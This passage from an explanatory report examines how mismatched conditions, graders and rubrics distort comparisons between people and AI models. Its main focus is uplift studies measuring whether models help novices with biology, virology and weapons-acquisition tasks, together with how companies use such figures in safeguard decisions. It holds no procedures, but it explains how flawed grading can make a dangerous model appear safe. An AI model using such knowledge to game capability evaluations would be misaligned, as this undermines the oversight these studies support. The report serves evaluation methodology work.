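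effective sample = expert marks ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − expert marks ÷ all answers)]

Suppose experts mark 50 of 1,000 answers and the autograder marks all of them. If the ρ² between their marks is 0.6, the result is about as precise as 116 expert marks would give, but if it is 0.2, the equivalent is only 62. The gain is often smaller for human answers because there are fewer of them. With 100 human answers and a ρ² of 0.6, 50 expert marks plus the autograder are equivalent to 71 expert marks, whereas having experts mark the other 50 answers gives 100. A sensible design would therefore have experts mark all the human answers and a random sample of the model's, without knowing which is which, and use the autograder only to extend the model sample.

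Every correction of this kind treats the experts' marks as correct, so it keeps any bias the experts have. The autograder's error rates can also vary within an arm, for instance between short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating these rates separately for different kinds of output, though each kind needs its own expert marks.

Readers can judge a corrected score only if the report shows how evaluators obtained it. Fiedler asks for each model's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and a statement of whether the models shared a correction. Arawjo adds the grader's exact version and prompt, how evaluators chose the answers for experts to mark, and the effective sample size. Reports that compare models with people need to give these figures separately for the human arm.

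### Linking scores through common questions

To compare students who took different versions of a test, examination boards often put the same questions, called anchors, in both versions. If one group does better on the anchors, the board treats that group as more able and uses the difference to work out how much harder one version was. Adjusting the scores on this basis is called equating.

Suppose people scored 60% on version A of a test, and a model scored 60% on version B. Twenty anchor questions appeared in both versions. People got 10 of them right and the model got 13, a difference of 0.62 in log-odds. Adding 0.62 to the log-odds of the people's score on version A gives the model an expected score of about 74% on that version, 14 points higher than the people's score.

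Equating works only if the anchor questions are equally fair to both groups. Suppose the model got three of them right because it had seen them in training, and would otherwise have got 10 right, as the people did. Its real level on version A is then 60%, and the 14-point lead comes entirely from the leaked questions. Anchors with images, unfamiliar notation or long answers can also distort the comparison. Because equating uses the anchors to adjust scores on the whole test, faults in a few of them affect the overall result.

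Evaluators can test anchors for differential item functioning and remove those that show it, but this may leave too few to be useful, and the test misses a bias that all the anchors share. Examination boards can usually assume that a question works in much the same way for this year's students as for last year's, but that assumption is in doubt when comparing people with models.

When people and models answered some of the same questions under the same conditions, it is safer to compare their scores on those questions alone. Epoch AI could do this for FrontierMath by scoring both only on the problems that its review left unchanged. The review changed 42% of the problems in the whole benchmark. If it changed the same share of the 23 problems that the human teams attempted, about 13 would remain. Each would be worth almost 8 percentage points, so only a large lead would be meaningful.

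### Reporting bounds or withdrawing the comparison

When evaluators can't correct a score, they can often still report the lowest and highest values it could have had, as with the seven-criterion range for the virology exercise. This takes almost no effort, and if a conclusion holds at both ends of the range, the mismatch doesn't change it. Bounds become less useful as mismatches accumulate, because five faults that could each move a gap by 4 points in either direction could together move it by 20.

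If the range is too wide to support any conclusion, evaluators should withdraw the comparison. They can still publish both scores, with a description of what each group did, but shouldn't put them side by side in a chart or rank them. Other comparisons in the study, like the one between the two human groups in the virology exercise, may be unaffected.

Withdrawal is also right when the available corrections disagree and there is no evidence for which to trust. On Fiedler's biology questions, prediction-powered estimates correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 5, and three of the four intervals missed the true value. In such cases, he advises weakening the claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable result.

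### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends on where the fault entered the scoring process.

| Mismatch | Best remedy | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction missing from one arm | Rerun one arm so that both have the same prompt | Re-grade all arms on the shared criteria, or report bounds |
| Different answer formats | Collect a new baseline in the same format | Compare only questions that both arms answered in one format, or withdraw |
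| Different scoring rules | Apply one rule to the saved answers | Report bounds, or withdraw |
| Different graders, or unequal grading errors | Have the same experts re-grade all arms blind | Correct each arm with its own expert-marked sample |
| Wrong answer key | Re-mark all arms with the corrected key, and retest them where the question changed | Compare only the unaffected questions |
| Different time, tools or attempts | Rerun under matched conditions | Compare saved answers at equal times, or average the saved attempts |

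When a comparison has several faults, evaluators should correct them in the order they arose. They should settle the instructions and working conditions first, then the answer key and rubric, and then measure the grader's errors. Sensitivity and specificity describe how a grader performs on particular answers under a particular rubric, so experts have to measure both again if the answers or the rubric change.

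## What mismatches do to conclusions about uplift

An uplift study compares people who have AI with people who don't, so evaluators can usually give both arms the same task, rubric and graders. A flaw in any of these affects both arms, but it can still change the uplift figure a great deal.

### Flaws that both arms share

Suppose the control arm scores 10% and the treatment arm 30% on a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, and each arm meets three of the criteria as often as the other seven. If nobody could meet those three, perhaps because the instructions never mention them, the scores would fall to 7% and 21%. If a careless grader instead gave everyone credit for those three, the scores would rise to 37% and 51%.

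| Rubric | Control | Treatment | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Three criteria out of reach | 7% | 21% | 14 points | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Three criteria free | 37% | 51% | 14 points | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The difference falls to 14 points whether nobody can meet the flawed criteria or everybody meets them automatically. The ratio stays at 3 in the first case but falls by more than half in the second.

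The unreachable criteria leave the ratio unchanged only because AI helped equally on all ten. If AI had helped only on the three unreachable criteria, the treatment arm would have met about 77% of those, had they been reachable, and 10% of the others. Because they were unreachable, both arms would score 7% and the measured uplift would disappear. If AI had made no difference on those three, the treatment arm would score 27% against the control arm's 7%, and the ratio would rise to 3.9. Evaluators therefore need to know which criteria a flaw affects as well as how many.

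A task that is too hard for everyone is the extreme case. In Zhang and colleagues' novice study, both arms scored zero on one of the coding tasks. That result does not show whether AI would help on a slightly easier version.

### The novice study's pooled result

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on eight benchmarks. Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so accuracy rose less than fourfold with AI, from about 5% to just over 17%. If control accuracy is 5%, the confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with AI, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the control level.

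The pooled figure also combines very different results:

| Test | Control | Treatment | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

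The virology test shows more uplift than the pathogen test when measured as a ratio, and the coding task shows more when measured in points. The pathogen test is nevertheless described in the paper's introduction as the most extreme case.

The virology test's ratio is sensitive to single answers. The study used 60 of the test's questions, with two participants on each. If one of the two worked without AI, the control arm's 5.1% amounts to about three correct answers. One more correct answer would have lowered the ratio to 4.2, and one fewer would have raised it to 8.3, while the difference between the arms would have stayed between 21 and 24 percentage points.

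The claim that AI helped novices on these tests is well supported, because both arms used the same answer format and scoring rule. Participants knew whether they had AI, and some may have tried less hard without it. But low effort could explain the virology result only if participants without AI missed four out of five questions they could have answered correctly. The ten people who took the short tests alternated between conditions, so anything they learned from AI on one question could have helped them on the next one without it, which would make uplift look too small.

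How far the result applies to other novices is much less certain, because the short tests depend on those ten people.

### Assisted novices against experts and models alone

Zhang and colleagues also claim that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The paper's text gives the novices' lead on two of these, 10.3 points on the pathogen test and 5.5 points on the virology test. Experts led by 7.2 points on the molecular biology test.

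These gaps are small for tests with so few questions. If one participant with AI answered each question, the novices led by about four questions out of 40 and three out of 60. The 95% margins of error on the novices' scores are about 15 points on the pathogen test, 11 on the virology test and 13 on the molecular biology test, so chance could explain any of the three gaps even if the experts' scores were exact.

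The novices had more time, which favored them, but the experts had the advantage of answering questions matched to their own fields. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI company's account of its first openly downloadable model, says the expert baselines for the pathogen and molecular biology tests used such matched questions. Given these opposing mismatches, the evidence supports saying that assisted novices scored in roughly the same range as experts, but not that they were better.

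The claim that models alone often beat assisted novices is better supported. On the molecular biology test, models led by 24 points, well beyond the 13-point margin. On LAB-Bench they led by 18 points (60.5% against 42.2%), about the size of the margin for 28 questions. Most of the known mismatches, such as the models' single attempt and any refusals, lower the models' scores, so removing them would probably widen the gap. But where the comparison uses the best of several models, choosing that model after seeing the scores makes models look somewhat better than they are.

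Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants got less help from the models than the models could have provided. Of the participants with AI, 83.1% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Some may have rejected correct answers or relied on models weaker than the one with the top score. The platform logged participants' queries, so the researchers could compare each final answer with the models' output in that session. This would show how often a participant discarded a correct answer and how often no model had produced one.

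When novices with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without AI. That difference is enough to raise a test score, but someone who is wrong more than half the time when certain would struggle with a task in which each step depends on the one before.

### A laboratory trial with a physical outcome

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, as opposed to answering questions about it. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no instruction beyond safety training, a short course on using language models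 and a statement of each task's goal.

The preregistered main outcome was the completion of three linked tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The length or style of an answer could hardly have affected this result, because participants submitted samples. The study mixed samples from both arms before assessment, and the staff who measured them didn't know who had used AI. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original value because participants had received too little material to reach it. They could not have chosen the change to favour one arm, since it applied to both and they made it before anyone learned who had used AI. But a shared change in the pass mark can still alter the ratio between arms, like the free criteria in the worked example.

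The trial had far less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the actual control rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. One more success in the AI arm would have made the two rates almost equal. The ratio of the AI arm's completion rate to the control arm's was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a completion rate anywhere from about a quarter as high with AI to 2.6 times as high.

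Measures of partial progress look better for AI. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but that analysis drops 25 participants after random assignment, which weakens randomisation's protection against bias. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Using a statistical model built after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

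As in written tests, a pass mark can hide gains that partial scores show. Here, passing required success on three difficult tasks, and almost nobody passed.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57, of whom 10 took the short tests | 153 |
| Task | Questions, coding and planning on a computer | Physical laboratory work |
| Maximum time | 13 hours on the longest task | 156 hours over eight weeks |
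| Outcome | Match with an answer key or rubric | Completion of three linked tasks |
| Data behind the main result | Many answers per person on the short tests | One yes-or-no result per person, nine successes in all |
| Without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |

The two results can both be true, because a person can know more answers and still fail at laboratory work. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it but asked for the right materials about as often, because the models frequently gave them wrong specifications. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that people learn hands-on technique better from a demonstration than from text. They also note that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work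 out what to ask.

But low power isn't the whole explanation. If AI had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.16, as in the novice study, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%. That is a 3.4-fold increase, above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. The lower end of the novice study's interval implies a rate of about 16%, a 2.4-fold increase, which the trial can't exclude. The trial is therefore evidence that mid-2025 models helped less with finishing this laboratory work than the novice study's headline figure suggests, though they may still have helped considerably. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so neither figure measures how much AI helps now.

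### Anthropic's uplift trials

AI companies run their own uplift trials before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) includes a trial on planning the acquisition of biological weapons, with a reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4. That ratio could mean a score of 63% against a control score of 25%, or 25% against 10%, which would be a much lower level of ability.

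Trials of this kind tend to be small. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as having "extremely small sample sizes", for example 8 to 10 participants. Suppose two groups of ten average 25% and 63%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The ratio of the averages would be about 2.5, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 4.3. A repeat of the trial with a later model could give a ratio of 2 or 3.5 even if that model were equally helpful.

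*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, also criticises the design of company trials. It describes Anthropic's assessments as expert judgments made without control groups, randomisation or preset statistical thresholds. That can't be true of every Anthropic trial, since the uplift figure of 2.53 requires a comparison group. It's a fairer criticism of expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model and give their opinion of it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's outside review found gaps in how Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's benchmark tests, but it did not check the uplift trial.

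Anthropic's *System Card* (November 2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 summarises a virology trial with expert participants. Those using the new model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, but they still made critical errors that left their protocols unworkable.

Counting critical errors addresses a weakness of rubric averages, which can change little even when the success rate changes a lot. Suppose a protocol has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time averages 95% on a rubric but produces a working protocol only 36% of the time. At 98% per step, the average rises by only 3 points, but the share of working protocols nearly doubles to 67%.

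Error counts have their own biases. Long answers tend to score higher on a rubric that rewards coverage, but they also have more room for mistakes, while an empty answer has no errors. The count also depends on what a grader considers critical. If one grader counts only mistakes that would certainly ruin the experiment and another counts anything risky, they will give the same protocols very different totals. Reporting rubric scores and critical errors together, as Anthropic does, makes either bias less likely to mislead readers.

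The results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are not comparable. The Opus 4 trial was about acquiring a weapon, and the Opus 4.5 trial was about virology. Zhang and colleagues describe the Claude 4 trial as a test of novices, while the Opus 4.5 participants were experts, who have less to gain from basic explanations and are better at spotting a model's mistakes. Opus 4.5 could therefore be the more helpful model and still have a lower ratio. Comparing models within the virology trial is safer if the participants, rubric and graders were the same for each model.

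### Uplift figures in threshold decisions

Anthropic uses such trials, along with benchmarks and expert opinion, to decide which level of safeguards a model needs. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for a stricter level, ASL-3, but released the model under that level because it could not clearly rule this out. Under that rule, a small and imprecise trial can justify extra safeguards, because uncertainty counts in favour of caution.

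A trial has to meet a higher standard when a company uses it to argue that safeguards are unnecessary. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross the next weapons threshold, which concerns help to a state's weapons programme. It called this conclusion "less clear" than it would like, and said it had a limited understanding of the actors involved and of how measured abilities translate into real risk. The remaining critical errors are reassuring only if the graders judged them correctly. A grader who calls too many mistakes critical would make a dangerous model look safe. In a novice trial, grading the control arm too harshly would instead make the model look more dangerous than it is.

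| Use of the figure | More harmful error | Mismatches that cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards | Uplift looks too small | Free criteria, tasks that almost nobody can do, control participants who secretly use AI |
| Telling scientists how much a tool will help them | Uplift looks too large | An instruction missing from the control arm, a grader who prefers AI-assisted prose |
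| Treating expert scores as an alarm level | Baseline is too high | Consensus scores, experts who answer only questions in their own field |

Evaluators sometimes deliberately bias scores upwards as a precaution. Anthropic, for example, tests several versions of a model during training, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever version scored highest. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but the same score would be a poor guide for a laboratory deciding whether to buy access to the released model.

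A trial that finds no uplift can support a decision against stronger safeguards only if it could have detected uplift. Reflection gave ten people access to its Beam model and ten access to a rival, Kimi K3, and asked each to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory procedure within five hours. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person earned 56 of the Kimi group's 66 points.

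Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, and it used the trial as one input to its rating of Beam's biological risk as "Limited". A rival model is a reasonable comparison for that rating, which concerns risk beyond that of comparable open models. But uplift means improvement over what people can do without AI, and the trial had no internet-only arm. Because so many scores were zero, the trial could also have missed large differences between models in how well people did on the easier parts of the work. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

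Gupta and colleagues propose a framework that fixes, before the trial starts, who counts as a novice, what the task covers, and how large and statistically secure a gain over public tools must be to count as material. Experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. In their study, plans written with AI sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but only radiological tasks showed confirmed material uplift. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without adding much to what people achieve with a search engine.

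The study measures two kinds of uplift, and a mismatch affects the second. The first is how much AI helps people write a plan from scratch, which the study measures fairly by comparing different groups on the same first day. The second is how much AI helps people improve an existing plan. To measure this, the study has one group write a plan without AI and revise it with AI on a second day. No group revises without AI, so some of the improvement may come from the extra day of work. If plans improved from 4 to 5 points out of 10 on the second day but would have reached 4.6 with another day of ordinary research, AI added only 0.4 points of the 1-point gain. A group that revised its plans with only a search engine would show how much of the gain came from AI.

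The choice between ratio and difference also matters for thresholds. Tripling a success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% adds two successes for every 1,000 people who try, while tripling it from 10% to 30% adds 200. A threshold expressed as a ratio treats these cases alike. Criteria that everyone meets also lower the ratio. If a rule required stronger safeguards at a ratio of 2, the model in the opening example would trigger it with a sound rubric, which gives a ratio of 3, but not with a rubric that includes three such criteria, which gives 1.4. With either flawed rubric, the model would also fall below a threshold of 15 percentage points, because each reduces the 20-point difference to 14.
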